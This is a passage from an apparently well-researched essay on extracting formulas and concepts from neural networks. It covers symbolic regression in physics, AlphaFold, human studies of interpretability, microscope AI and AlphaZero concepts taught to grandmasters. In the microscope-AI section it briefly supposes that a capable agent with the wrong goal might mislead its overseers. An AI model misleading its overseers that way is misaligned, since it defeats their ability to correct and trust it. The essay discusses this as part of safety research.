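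To test whether the formula had captured more than the training data, the researchers trained a new network without the 20% of halos in the densest surroundings. Symbolic regression on this network gave a formula of the same form. On the excluded halos, the network's error rose from 0.063 to 0.142, but the formula's rose only from 0.081 to 0.089. One would expect this if the network had learned an approximate version of a short rule and had also fitted details of its training data. If the formula's error had risen as much as the network's, the formula would more likely have been a convenient summary of the halos it was fitted to.

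### Newton's law from real orbits

In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022), Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues applied this approach to the real solar system. They used 30 years of positions and velocities for the Sun, the planets and the larger moons (31 bodies in total). They gave each body one adjustable number instead of its known mass, and fitted these numbers along with the network's weights during training.

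PySR tested over 100 million formulas on the trained network, and the best-scoring one was Newton's law of gravity. The formula also predicted the orbits better than the network, whose predictions drifted away from the true orbits after several months. The masses fitted with the network were wrong by 9.1 percent on average. When Lemos and colleagues replaced the network with the formula and refitted the masses, the error fell to 1.6 percent. The masses were least accurate for bodies that hardly affect the others' motion, such as Venus, because the orbits contain little information about their masses.

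The model had a lot of physics built in. It divided the total interaction on each body by that body's adjustable number to get its acceleration, as in Newton's second law, and it made the pulls between two bodies equal and opposite, as in his third. Lemos and colleagues say that the result was possible only with such assumptions. Force and mass were easy to find in the network because its designers had included a separate variable for each. The experiment shows that people can extract a familiar law from an accurate network, but it gives less reason to expect this in subjects where nobody knows which variables to include.

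### Accurate orbits without a law of gravity

A network designed without those places gave a very different result. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated planets orbiting suns and trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions were accurate even for solar systems outside its training data. The researchers then trained it briefly on a small set of examples to output the force on a planet. If the network had already learned to represent orbits in terms of Newtonian mechanics, a few examples should have been enough.

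The network predicted the orbits accurately but the forces poorly. When Vafa and colleagues used symbolic regression to find the law behind its force predictions, they got a different nonsensical formula for each slice of the data. Anyone who saw the accurate orbits and only one of these formulas might have taken it for a strange new law. Repeating the regression on another sample is therefore an easy and useful check.

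Vafa and colleagues also developed a more general test, which they applied, for example, to networks trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. They gave every board position a random label of 0 or 1, then trained each network on a few labelled games and looked at how it labelled others. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. A network that keeps track of the board should give such sequences the same label, and should often give different labels to different boards. The networks tended instead to treat alike any boards that allowed the same next moves. That information is enough to predict a legal move, but it leaves out much of the board.

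Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the network's failure on orbits partly to how it received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own list of numbers, random at first. The network therefore had to learn that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001, and it learned this only roughly. The best linear estimate of a bin's position from its numbers explained 86 percent of the variation, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. A network that represents distances inaccurately has little chance of calculating gravity. Using fewer bins helped. Liu and colleagues also replaced the bins with the coordinates themselves, with noise added during training to keep small errors from building up, and this gave better predictions.

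The length of the input record also mattered. Given a long record of past positions, the network fitted an ellipse to the orbit and continued it, much as Kepler did. When Liu and colleagues gave it only the most recent positions, its internal activity came to represent the gravitational force. If the time steps are short, Newton's law can predict the next position from only the current one and the one before it.

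There are at least two short accounts of how to predict an orbit, and the network's design affects which one it learns. Vafa and colleagues had left out the planets' pull on one another, so an accurate prediction needed only an ellipse. Their network's failure with forces therefore doesn't show that it had learned no short account, though its imprecise representation of distance suggests that it hadn't learned Kepler's account cleanly either. Liu and colleagues restricted the record because they knew that Newton's law depends only on the immediate past. Someone studying an unfamiliar system would have to try several such restrictions without knowing which answer to expect.

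### Counting variables in a video

These experiments all started with positions, and sometimes other quantities, that people had chosen to record. In *Automated discovery of fundamental variables hidden in experimental data*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022) started with video instead. They tried to find how many variables a system needs and a set of variables that works.

Their program first trains a network to compress video frames into a list of numbers and to produce the following frames from that list. The list is longer than necessary, so the program estimates how many of its numbers can vary independently. Each moment of the video corresponds to a point whose coordinates are the numbers in its list. If the points lie along a curve, doubling the distance searched around a point about doubles the number of neighbours found. On a surface the number rises about fourfold, and with four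 variables about 16-fold. The program therefore uses the distances between neighbouring points to estimate the number of variables. It then trains another network to compress the long list into that many numbers, which Chen and colleagues call neural state variables, and to restore the list from them. Finally, it learns how these variables change from one moment to the next.

One test was a double pendulum, a pendulum that hangs from the end of another. Physicists describe its state with four variables, the angle and angular velocity of each arm. The program estimated 4.7 variables, according to Columbia Engineering (2022), the researchers' university. Ordinary rounding would give 5, but the preprint, *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* (2021), rounds to the nearest even number, 4. This makes sense for mechanical systems because every position has a velocity, but the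 researchers supplied that piece of physics themselves.

Later work suggests the estimates are rough. In *Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition* (2024), the same method gave 3.52 for a double pendulum, while a newer method gave 4.02. For an elastic pendulum with six variables, the older method gave 4.46, which would round to 4, and the newer one gave 6.00.

The program predicted the double pendulum's motion well with four variables. Two of them loosely matched the angles of the arms. The researchers compared the other two with velocities, energies and combinations of known quantities, but none matched perfectly. When they restarted the program, it found the same number of variables, but they were different ones.

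They also filmed systems that had no standard set of variables. The program found eight variables each for a lava lamp and an "air dancer" (the inflatable figure that waves outside car showrooms), and 24 for flames in a fireplace. Kramer points out in *Learning state variables for physical systems*, a commentary published alongside the work, that variables found this way have no units and that an expert still has to work out what they mean.

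### The same motion in different coordinates

A mass on a spring is a simpler system, and it shows how a program can find a correct set of variables that nobody recognises. In suitable units, its position x changes at a rate equal to its velocity v, and v changes at the rate −x. The table gives this law in three sets of variables.

| Variables | Rate of change of the first | Rate of change of the second |
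|---|---|---|
| position x and velocity v | v | −x |
| p = x + v³ and q = v | q − 3pq² + 3q⁵ | q³ − p |
| r and θ, where x = r cos θ and v = r sin θ | 0 | −1 |

Anyone who knows p and q can recover the position as p − q³, so no information is lost. All three versions predict the same motion, but few people would recognise a spring in the middle row. The last row is simpler than the usual version, since r, the size of the swing, never changes and θ changes at a constant rate. Unfamiliar variables can therefore make a system easier or harder to understand.

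The same thing happens in general. Suppose that F is a rule that takes a set of variables s from one moment to the next, and that T is any way of remixing the variables that can be undone. The remixed variables T(s) then follow the rule

undo T, apply F, apply T

and give the same predictions. If the training rewards only accurate predictions, it has no reason to prefer one mix to another. The length of the law does depend on the mix, which is another case of a description's length depending on its language.

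The unidentified variables of the double pendulum must be largely of this kind. Two angles and two angular velocities completely determine its state, so any other set of variables that also does so is a remix of them. Comparing the machine's variables with known quantities one at a time can easily fail to find a match, just as p matches neither x nor v. In the preprint, a small network could recover known quantities from the whole set of variables, which suggests that the remix is not extremely complicated. There is no such evidence for the 24 flame variables, because there is no known set to compare them with.

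Extra requirements can rule out many of the confusing mixes of variables. In Cranmer and colleagues' networks, messages must add up like forces, which leaves only linear mixes, and these are easy to undo. Chen and colleagues' program had no such requirement. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) describes a version that favours variables that change smoothly. These variables follow orderly paths, whereas the paths without the constraint are "highly disorganized". *Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition* reports that the older method's variables jump abruptly mid-video, while those from its own method change continuously. For a single pendulum, one of the new method's variables falls as the angle of the arm rises, so a person can identify it from a graph.

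Researchers can investigate an opaque set of variables by asking for smoother ones, or by trying to predict known quantities from all of them together, before they decide that the machine has found something foreign. If the law becomes short after such a change, it was obscure because of the coordinates. If no such change helps and a few variables still predict well, people may have to learn new concepts, as they once did with energy.

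### AlphaFold

Other subjects may have no short account to find, and protein structure is the most famous possible example. A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 main kinds, and most proteins fold into a particular shape. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind described in 2021, predicts the positions of a protein's atoms from its amino acid sequence and similar sequences from other organisms. It also estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is. In a 2020 competition, its typical error in placing a protein's backbone was about a ten-millionth of a millimetre, less than the width of an atom. The model has roughly 93 million weights, or about 3 billion bits at 32 bits each.

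A much shorter description of what determines protein shapes already exists. Christian Anfinsen argued in 1973 that a protein normally takes the shape with the lowest free energy in its surroundings. If so, its amino acid sequence and the laws of physics are enough to determine its shape, and those laws can be written on one page. Computing the shape from them is extremely slow. In 2011, researchers with a purpose-built supercomputer simulated the folding of 12 proteins, none longer than 80 amino acids, and even then they used approximate forces. AlphaFold can predict, in minutes, the shape of a protein several times as long.

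Physics is a short but slow description of protein structure, while AlphaFold is a long but fast one. Bennett's concept of logical depth allows for this, since a longer description of an object can run much faster than the shortest one. Nobody knows whether a description exists that is both short and fast, which is what most people would hope to get from studying AlphaFold.

People understand part of how AlphaFold works. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often survives only if the other changes too, so positions that change together across related proteins are likely to be close together in the fold. Biologists used this principle before AlphaFold, and it explains why the related sequences help so much. Structures predicted from this principle alone, though, are much less accurate than AlphaFold's.

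The evidence about what else AlphaFold has learned is mixed. In 2022 James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov gave it candidate shapes for proteins without the related sequences, and found that its confidence scores were a good guide to which shapes were nearly correct. They argued that it had learned an approximation to the physical energy that a protein minimises. In 2025 Matthew Masters and colleagues tested models, including its successor AlphaFold 3, that also predict where small molecules attach to proteins. When they replaced the amino acids that hold a molecule in place with ones that shouldn't be able to, the models often still put the molecule in the same spot, although a model that relied on the physical forces should have moved it.

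These experiments tested different models on different tasks, so both conclusions could be right. Neither gives a formula for protein structure, and nobody appears to have extracted one from AlphaFold that comes close to its accuracy. That is only weak evidence that no such formula exists, because the networks that yielded formulas for forces had a layout designed to make extraction possible.

How accuracy improves with length would be better evidence. In one of Cranmer and colleagues' simulations of a force like gravity, the error of the best formula fell from 914 to 18 as its complexity rose from 8 to 20, and hardly changed at 22. This levelling off suggests that the formula has captured the rule. If researchers built larger and larger intelligible models of protein structure, and each addition improved accuracy only slightly with no levelling off, protein structure would look more like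 a long list of separate regularities. Even then, the result would apply only to the variables they used, because another set might make the list much shorter.

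## Experiments on whether shorter models are easier for people

People who replace a neural network with a short formula usually expect the formula to be easier to understand. Researchers have tested this by giving people models of different sizes and asking them to predict what the models will do, apply them to new cases or judge how convincing they are. Participants in these studies receive the rule, much as a scientist receives the output of a search, instead of having to discover it from examples as in the concept-learning experiments.

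### Which formulas people can follow

Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, generated 1,000 random formulas of the kind that a genetic programming search starts from. They recruited 334 people through university departments, Reddit and Twitter, and each person answered eight multiple-choice questions. Half the questions asked for a result or a graph. For example, a reader might see

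(5x₁ + 1) / cos(x₂ − 3.14)

with x₁ = 8 and x₂ = 6.28, and have to pick the closest of four numbers. The cosine is almost exactly −1, so the answer is −41. The other questions asked how a formula behaves as one variable changes, such as whether it ever becomes negative. The two kinds of question roughly correspond to reading and using a formula. Participants also rated their confidence in each answer.

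Virgolin and colleagues then grouped similar formulas, multiplied each group's share of correct answers by the average confidence, and fitted a formula to the results:

score = 79.1 − 0.2s − 0.5o − 3.4f − 4.5c

Here s is the number of nodes, o is the number of operators, f is the number of operators other than plus, minus, times and divide, and c is the number of times one of those other operators acts directly on the result of another. A score of 100 would mean that everyone answered correctly and with full confidence.

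Adding one more variable to a sum costs 0.9 points, because it adds two nodes and one operator. Taking the sine of a formula costs 4.1 points, or 8.6 if the formula already ends in something like a cosine or a root. That second layer of nesting lowers the score as much as nine or ten extra terms in a sum. By this measure, a sum of 16 variables, with 31 nodes, is about as easy to follow as sin(exp(x/y)), with five. (The survey had powers, roots, sines and cosines but no exponentials, although Virgolin and colleagues later applied the score to them.)

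This is the most direct evidence that node count is a poor measure of how hard a small formula is to follow. However, the fit explains only about half the variation between 73 groups of formulas. Longer formulas also tend to contain more operators of every kind, so the small penalty for length may partly reflect how the fit happened to divide the effect between length and operators. Virgolin and colleagues combined the two kinds of question into one score, so the score can't show whether length interferes more with reading a formula or with using it. The formulas were also random and described nothing, so participants had no phenomenon to explain.

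### Two features or eight

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues gave people models of something familiar, the prices of New York apartments. In four online experiments, 3,800 participants estimated prices with the help of a model that added up a contribution from each feature. One version used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area. Another used eight features, including the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Some participants saw the formula, while others saw only the prices it produced. Both versions gave the same rounded price for almost every apartment, so any difference in people's performance had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

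The first experiment had 1,250 participants, some of whom were given no model. The others had to guess the price their model would predict for each apartment before seeing its prediction. People who could see the two-feature formula made the smallest errors. Those who could see the eight-feature formula made larger errors than people who saw no formula. The second experiment repeated this with 750 new participants and prices closer to the American average. So a description that requires only multiplication and addition can be long enough to make people worse at predicting a model than if they had seen only its predictions.

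People also seem to have remembered the short formula. In a pilot study, participants who had seen it made first estimates for new apartments that were closer to the model's price, even before they saw that price. They had probably begun to use the formula themselves.

Seeing the formula did not help people catch its mistakes. For one test, the researchers made up an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it valued this apartment at $700,000 more than an identical one with a single bathroom. All the participants with a model overestimated the price compared with people who had no model, and those who could see the formula overestimated it the most.

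Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the odd apartment. Two further experiments support this. In one, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and seeing the formula then made no difference. In the other, with 800 people, a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms removed the disadvantage of seeing the formula. People can predict the model's price just by reading the formula, but to catch its mistakes they must also compare it with what they know about apartments. The participants had that knowledge but often failed to apply it.

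The researchers, however, saw from reading the formula that it overvalued extra bathrooms, and they designed the apartment to exploit this mistake. They remark that a hidden model would have made this harder. The same two-feature formula therefore helped specialists looking for a weakness, although it distracted lay people who were estimating prices.

### New concepts and extra lines

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, separated several kinds of complexity that a single measure of length combines. They wrote rule sets that imitated the output of rule-learning programs. The rules described an alien's food preferences in various situations, or which drugs suited its symptoms, so participants could not rely on prior knowledge. Participants had to choose a suitable food or drug, check someone else's choice, or decide whether the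 choice would still be right if one circumstance changed.

The researchers recruited 900 people online and analysed the results of 367. They excluded most of the others for getting practice questions wrong. The table shows how much each change to the rules altered the average time people took to answer correctly.

| Change to the rules | Food, seconds | Drugs, seconds |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.0 | +1.2 |
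| One more item in each rule's conclusion | +1.6 | +2.4 |
| One more new concept | +5.9 | +6.0 |
| Writing the concepts out in full instead of naming them | −7.9 | −13.0 |
| One more repetition of each condition | +0.9 | +1.9 |

Adding one new concept, meaning a combination of conditions that recurs in the rules, slowed people about as much as adding five or six lines. The effect of repetition was too small to distinguish from chance. None of the changes had a clear effect on accuracy, probably because Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed. All three tasks mainly measure how well people read the rules. The question about a changed circumstance comes closest to measuring how well they use them, and people got it wrong more often than the simplest task.

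Lage and colleagues had expected names for the concepts to save time, and the result seems to contradict the idea that a good vocabulary makes descriptions easier. But each named concept appeared only twice in a set of rules, and every question was about a different alien, so participants had little chance to recover the time they spent learning a name. Lage and colleagues also suggest that people may have lost time looking in two places, the definition and the rule. An experiment that kept the same concepts for several weeks could measure how quickly the extra time decreases with practice.

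People don't always prefer shorter rules. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, collected nearly 3,000 judgments from 390 people on the plausibility of rules that programs had learned in four subject areas. They found no evidence of a preference for shorter rules, and in two of the areas people tended to prefer longer ones.

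They define plausibility as a person's willingness to accept a rule as an explanation, and distinguish it from comprehensibility, which they measure by how few mistakes people make when they apply the rule. A rule that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones is comprehensible but not plausible. Plausibility is therefore not one of the three grades of understanding. A longer rule may be more convincing because it mentions more conditions that sound relevant, even though each added condition can only reduce the number of cases the rule covers. The specialist who rated how far to trust the COVID-19 formulas was judging their plausibility.

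### Programs that teach people

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes a stricter test that the computer scientist Donald Michie proposed in 1988. A weak learner improves its predictions as it sees more data. A strong learner also states what it has learned in explicit symbols. An ultra-strong learner also teaches what it has learned to people, who must then perform measurably better than they would have by studying the data alone. A program that prints a short formula therefore meets the ultra-strong standard only if the formula improves people's performance in this way.

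*Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, a 2018 paper by Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, reported what seems to have been the first demonstration. They used inductive logic programming, in which a program learns rules from examples and writes them in formal logic. Such programs can also invent intermediate concepts. For example, a program learning the meaning of "grandparent" might invent the concept of a parent but call it something like p1, leaving the reader to work out what it means.

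In a first experiment, Muggleton and colleagues found that people's comprehension depended on these anonymous names as well as on the program's complexity. The double pendulum's unnamed variables pose the same problem on a larger scale. In a second experiment, people could not reliably work out a relational concept from examples, but they could apply the definition that a program called Metagol had learned. This is good evidence that people can follow a machine's rule they failed to find themselves, but weaker evidence that they could use or explain it.

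### The cognitive window

A machine's explanation can also make people worse at a task. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) first tried to teach people a program's strategy for noughts and crosses. The explanations had no consistent effect in three trials with London undergraduates, German schoolchildren and online workers. Most of the adults already played well, and the children seemed overwhelmed.

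The researchers then disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game, in which players take turns to occupy nine territories on three islands. A player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. Each territory corresponds to a square on the noughts and crosses grid, but few people notice. A pair is two of the three territories that a player needs to win, with the third still empty.

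Ninety online workers took part, and Ai and colleagues compared 58 of them whose first scores were neither very high nor very low. All 58 saw the correct moves for nine practice positions. Half also saw explanations, in words and pictures, that the researchers had based on the learned program.

| Position | The program's strategy | Short enough to learn? | Less work than searching? | Effect of the explanation |
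|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win in one move | Make the move that wins | Yes | No | No clear difference |
| Win in two moves | Make two pairs and leave the opponent with none | Yes | Yes | Better (p = 0.028) |
| Win in three moves | Make exactly one pair, so that you can still win in two moves after the opponent replies | No | Yes | Worse (p = 0.005) |

Ai and colleagues account for this pattern with a "cognitive window", meaning that an explanation helps only if it is short enough to learn and also saves people work when they apply it.

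To set the limit on length, they count how many different programs a person would have to choose between. If a program has n rules with at most j conditions each, built from p basic concepts and m templates, there are up to

mⁿ × p⁽¹⁺ʲ⁾ⁿ

possibilities. The Island Game program used four templates, two concepts and at most two conditions. Every rule therefore multiplies the number of programs by 4 × 2³, or 32, which makes five bits per rule. From participants' descriptions of their own strategies, the researchers estimated that online workers could handle two rules and a small group of university students could handle four. That is 10 and 20 bits. The strategy for winning in three moves has seven rules, or 35 bits, which is less than it takes to pick out a five-state Turing machine.

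The limit on work applies to the number of symbols a person has to process while carrying out a rule. A board counts as 10 symbols, one for the board itself and one for each territory. Finding a single legal move takes 34, because the person has to consider the position before and after it. An explanation can help only if following it requires fewer symbols than solving the problem from the rules of the game alone. To win in one move, the program tries a move and checks whether it wins, which is what anyone would do anyway. To win in two, it counts pairs, so people who do the same no longer have to imagine each of the opponent's replies.

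The two limits correspond roughly to description length and running time. Most measures of a model's simplicity, including node count, cover only description length. Ai and colleagues think the explanations for three-move wins did harm because people remembered only part of the strategy. Someone who remembers to make exactly one pair but forgets the rest may well play worse than someone who just looks ahead.

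The window fits the results well, but the researchers estimated the limits on length from the same experiments they used to test the idea. The groups had only 29 people each, and the student sample, with 13, was too small to confirm either effect. A much stronger test would be to measure the limits on one group and use them to predict which explanations will help or harm another.

Some participants also had to write down why they had made particular moves, which is the closest any of these experiments comes to testing whether people can explain a model. The explanations for two-move wins improved people's choices, but only 2 of 37 answers from online workers who had seen them described the strategy clearly and completely, compared with 1 of 33 from those who had not. For three-move wins, none of the 86 answers from workers and students did so.

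### How much teaching changes the result

Most participants in these experiments were online workers or students, and Ai and colleagues limited participants to about an hour. Scientists, by contrast, may study a formula for years and choose problems in a field they already know. The experiments therefore show what people can take in quickly, and the observed limits, such as two rules or fewer than eight features, could be far too low for an expert. Researchers have also taught a chess program's concepts to grandmasters, who differ greatly from these participants.

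*Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022), a follow-up to the Island Game, reports that people understood concepts better when they learned them in order of increasing complexity. Some participants rediscovered divide-and-conquer, the strategy of splitting a problem into smaller ones. If people can learn a few rules at a time and treat each group as a single step, the cognitive window's limit applies to each lesson rather than to the whole program. People who were confused by a seven-rule strategy might then be able to learn it.

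*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could write such lessons. Participants learned to find a fault in an electrical circuit by choosing the test that best narrows down the possibilities. With eight suspect parts, a test that splits them into two groups of four provides one bit of information, while a test that separates one part from the other seven provides only 0.54 bits. A logic program had learned the strategy from a series of small circuits, and language models translated it into plain English. The researchers checked the best-rated explanations and chose which to use.

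The analysis covered 144 people, of whom 40 had no explanation, 62 read the language models' explanations and 42 read shorter ones written by experts. Everyone then chose tests for new circuits, blocked water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list, all of which reward the same strategy. The three groups did not differ significantly on any of these tasks. Three language models, two of which had also written explanations, had rated explanations generated by language models above hand-made templates from earlier studies. Those high ratings did not predict whether people would learn.

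The only difference among the 56 people who had done best on their first question was on the circuits, where those who read the experts' explanations outscored those with no explanation by about one standard deviation. The machine-written explanations made no difference. The experts stated the main decision rule and little else, while the language models wrote longer and more carefully structured texts. Shorter explanations may therefore have helped, but only people who were already coping with the task. Ai and colleagues call this analysis exploratory because they divided the participants this way only after finding no overall effect. The two kinds of text also differed in more than length.

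The language models in the trial dated from early 2025 or before, and current ones might write better explanations. Participants also read fixed texts and couldn't ask questions, so the result is weak evidence about how well an AI tutor could teach if it found out which step a learner had missed and explained it again.

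## What this means for learning from models instead of deploying them

The most valuable things an AI system could teach us would be things no human teacher knows. Some AI safety researchers have proposed getting such knowledge by looking inside trained models instead of letting the models act. Evan Hubinger described the proposal in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) after long discussions with Olah, who then led an OpenAI team studying the inner workings of neural networks. Olah called the description accurate and credited Nick Cammarata with the name "microscope AI".

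### Microscopes and agents

Researchers train a network to predict a large body of data, then inspect its weights and internal activity to find the regularities it has learned. They use these regularities to make their own decisions. Olah uses Google Translate to show how this differs from ordinary use. People usually want translations from it, but someone inspecting its network would want the knowledge of language it built up in order to translate, and might learn a rule of grammar without translating anything.

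An agent chooses actions for their consequences, so an agent with the wrong goal can do damage directly, and a capable one might mislead its overseers. A microscope takes no actions in the world. Olah also thinks that systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives rewards, can go wrong in many more ways than systems trained only to predict. But researchers can study a reinforcement learner after training without giving it anything to do, so how they use a model matters as well as how they trained it. Even if they train a very capable model only to predict and use it only as a microscope, the training itself may still be unsafe.

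Olah agreed that microscopes would probably lose out to agents, which are more useful to most customers. He put more hope in other uses of interpretability, such as checking a model for dangerous behavior before release. Hubinger added that a group of developers with a long lead over its rivals might be able to rely on microscopes for some time.

By 2025 a few scientists were working this way. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists several examples, including a network that other researchers trained on defendants' photographs and judges' decisions to see how faces influence judges. According to the paper, most scientists still can't use the approach because it takes expertise in machine learning, interpretability and the subject itself, and few people have all three. Someone who doesn't know the subject well might see a new regularity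 and not realise that it was new.

### Olah's curve

Olah expects interpretability to fall, rise and fall again as models become more capable. The simplest models, such as a linear regression, are easy to interpret. Somewhat larger ones are harder. Olah theorizes that they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and represent confused mixtures instead, and that the concepts become crisp with more capacity. He found InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, easier to interpret than the older and weaker AlexNet. He expects this improvement to continue until models reach roughly human performance. Beyond that, he expects their concepts to stay crisp but become alien, meaning that people lack them or can learn them only with great effort.

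Someone asked Olah where AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself to play Go better than any person, would fall on the curve. He said he could only speculate, but it probably had abstractions no human player had thought of. He hoped that people could still understand them with effort, and described the downward slope as a region of abstractions that are very useful but take more and more work to master. On this account, alien abstractions get steadily harder to learn without necessarily becoming impossible.

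The curve is a sketch with no data and no units on either axis. Olah's evidence for the rise comes from his experience with image networks, and nobody appears to have tested the whole shape since. ARC's 432-weight network is difficult to explain, which fits the idea that models with too little capacity form confused abstractions, but one network can't show that more capacity would have helped.

Two studies of chess networks provide some evidence about highly capable models. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022) recovered many human chess concepts from the internal activity of a program that had learned only by playing against itself. A program can therefore play at a superhuman level and still represent many familiar concepts. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder et al., 2025) examined a different network that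 plays at grandmaster level. Concepts such as control of the centre could be detected with up to 85 percent accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50 to 65 percent in the deeper ones. The paper describes this as a drift toward alien representations.

That drift is weaker evidence for the curve than it seems, because Lomasov and colleagues compared layers within one network, while Olah's curve compares networks of different ability. The deeper layers also have to choose a move, so a concept such as control of the centre may disappear once the network has used it, without anything incomprehensible replacing it. To plot the curve properly, researchers would have to train increasingly strong networks on one task and record how much work it took people to understand each of them equally well.

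### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

The best direct evidence that people can learn a machine's unfamiliar concepts also comes from chess. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero that human players lacked and tried to teach them to four grandmasters. A peer-reviewed version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, appeared in 2025.

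AlphaZero chooses a move by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. For a given position, Schut and colleagues compared the continuation AlphaZero preferred with worse ones it had considered. They looked for a weighted sum of the values in one layer of the network that was higher along the preferred continuation than along the worse ones (or lower, for a concept that the preferred moves avoid), using as few nonzero weights as possible. The list of weights is called a concept vector. The researchers could then use this vector to find other positions in which AlphaZero's plan follows the same pattern, and turn them into puzzles.

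Most vectors found this way are useless. To filter them out, the researchers took another network that hadn't learned each concept, trained it on examples, and checked whether it improved at similar positions. This removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. They then compared AlphaZero's games with human games and dropped vectors that contained nothing specific to AlphaZero's games. That removed 27.1 percent of the remainder, leaving fewer than 2 percent of the original candidates.

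In one of the resulting puzzles, White's queen and rooks are lined up against a weakened king, and most players would capture on that side of the board and press the attack. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to the first rank to regroup the pieces on the other side. The plan is slow and gives Black time to respond, but in AlphaZero's evaluation it is the only way to keep the advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, but say that such labels oversimplify.

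The four players, who included former and current world champions, first attempted puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's moves, and finally attempted new puzzles built on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Player | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0% | 42% |
| Second | 33% | 58% |
| Third | 25% | 42% |
| Fourth | 38% | 44% |

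All four players improved, but the samples were small. Each player saw between 36 and 48 puzzles over the three stages, and the percentages are consistent with tests of 12 puzzles for three players and 16 for the fourth. If those were the test sizes, the four together went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. Only the first player's gain, taken alone, would be hard to attribute to luck. One of the concepts also wasn't conveyed successfully.

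Schut and colleagues describe no control group. The players may have improved partly through practice, because the second set of puzzles was easier, or because they noticed that the answers tended to be quiet, surprising moves and started looking for them. A control group that studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions would have shown how much of the gain came from the particular concepts. The scores measure agreement with AlphaZero, so they don't show that anyone went on to win more games. The 2025 version says only that the results "suggest" an improvement.

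The grandmasters learned the concepts from examples. They never saw the vectors, which would have meant nothing to them, and nobody described the concepts to them in words. Schut and colleagues thought the grandmasters' comments showed that they understood and appreciated the plans, but the scores measure only whether they could use the concepts. The experiment therefore supports Olah's hope that people can learn some unfamiliar abstractions with effort, but it doesn't show whether they could understand a short description of one.

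The study also can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge humans could learn. The researchers discarded any concept that another network failed to learn, so the grandmasters saw only concepts that had already been taught to a network. Some of the discarded vectors may have represented something too difficult for the other network, but many were probably noise from the search.

### What the microscope might deliver

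In most sciences, nobody could teach what a model has learned by setting puzzles with known answers, and researchers would want a written description. If they can read the description but not explain it, what they gain depends on what kind of description it is.

A recent finding about Alzheimer's disease is a coarse summary of how a model detects it. Blood contains loose fragments of DNA, many of them from dying cells. The company Prima Mente trained a model with 7 billion weights on DNA sequences and the chemical marks attached to them, and used it to tell patients from healthy people by these fragments. In January 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire published *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, which examines how the model does this. Goodfire used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into many components,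 only a few of which are active at a time. Nine components accounted for most of the model's success, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length.

This was surprising because researchers had used fragment length to look for cancer, but nobody had applied it systematically to Alzheimer's, where earlier work concentrated on the chemical marks. Goodfire then stopped using the large model and built an ordinary statistical classifier from 11 measurements of fragment length, chosen from 2,478 candidates. They tested it on 25 people from a separate study. Given one patient and one healthy person, it would rank the patient as more likely to have the disease 78 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

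With so few people, the true figure could plausibly be from 56 to 95 percent. A classifier built from the chemical marks scored 55 percent, but its range is 29 to 79, so the two might be equally good. All these figures come from Goodfire itself, which acknowledges that fragment length may reflect how people collected the samples and that only laboratory work could establish a biological cause.

Doctors can read this classifier and could use it if it holds up, but nobody can yet explain it. So far, it has given people a reason to measure fragment length before thousands of other things, which is also how Goodfire present the finding. People could easily learn this from the model because biologists already knew what fragment length was. If the nine components had matched nothing that anyone measures, like the unnamed variables for the double pendulum, the researchers would have had much more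 trouble turning them into a classifier or even describing them.

Someone who can read a generating rule but can't explain why it works can still reproduce the known data, calculate new cases and compare the results with experiments. But without an explanation, they have little idea where the rule stops working. For example, someone who knew only Kepler's data might trust the tanh formula for the planets, while an astronomer who understood gravity would reject it.

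The lack of an explanation matters less when a proof has been checked, because mathematicians can still build on the result. But a proof they can't explain gives them few ideas for solving other problems.

If inspecting a model yields nothing simpler than the model itself, people have only a better predictor. They may still benefit greatly from it. Biologists use the protein structures that AlphaFold predicts without knowing how the network arrived at them, and can check the important ones in the laboratory. But then they are using the model's outputs, which inspecting the model was supposed to make unnecessary. Whether this is dangerous depends on what the model predicts and who acts on the predictions.

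### Whether safety requires understanding

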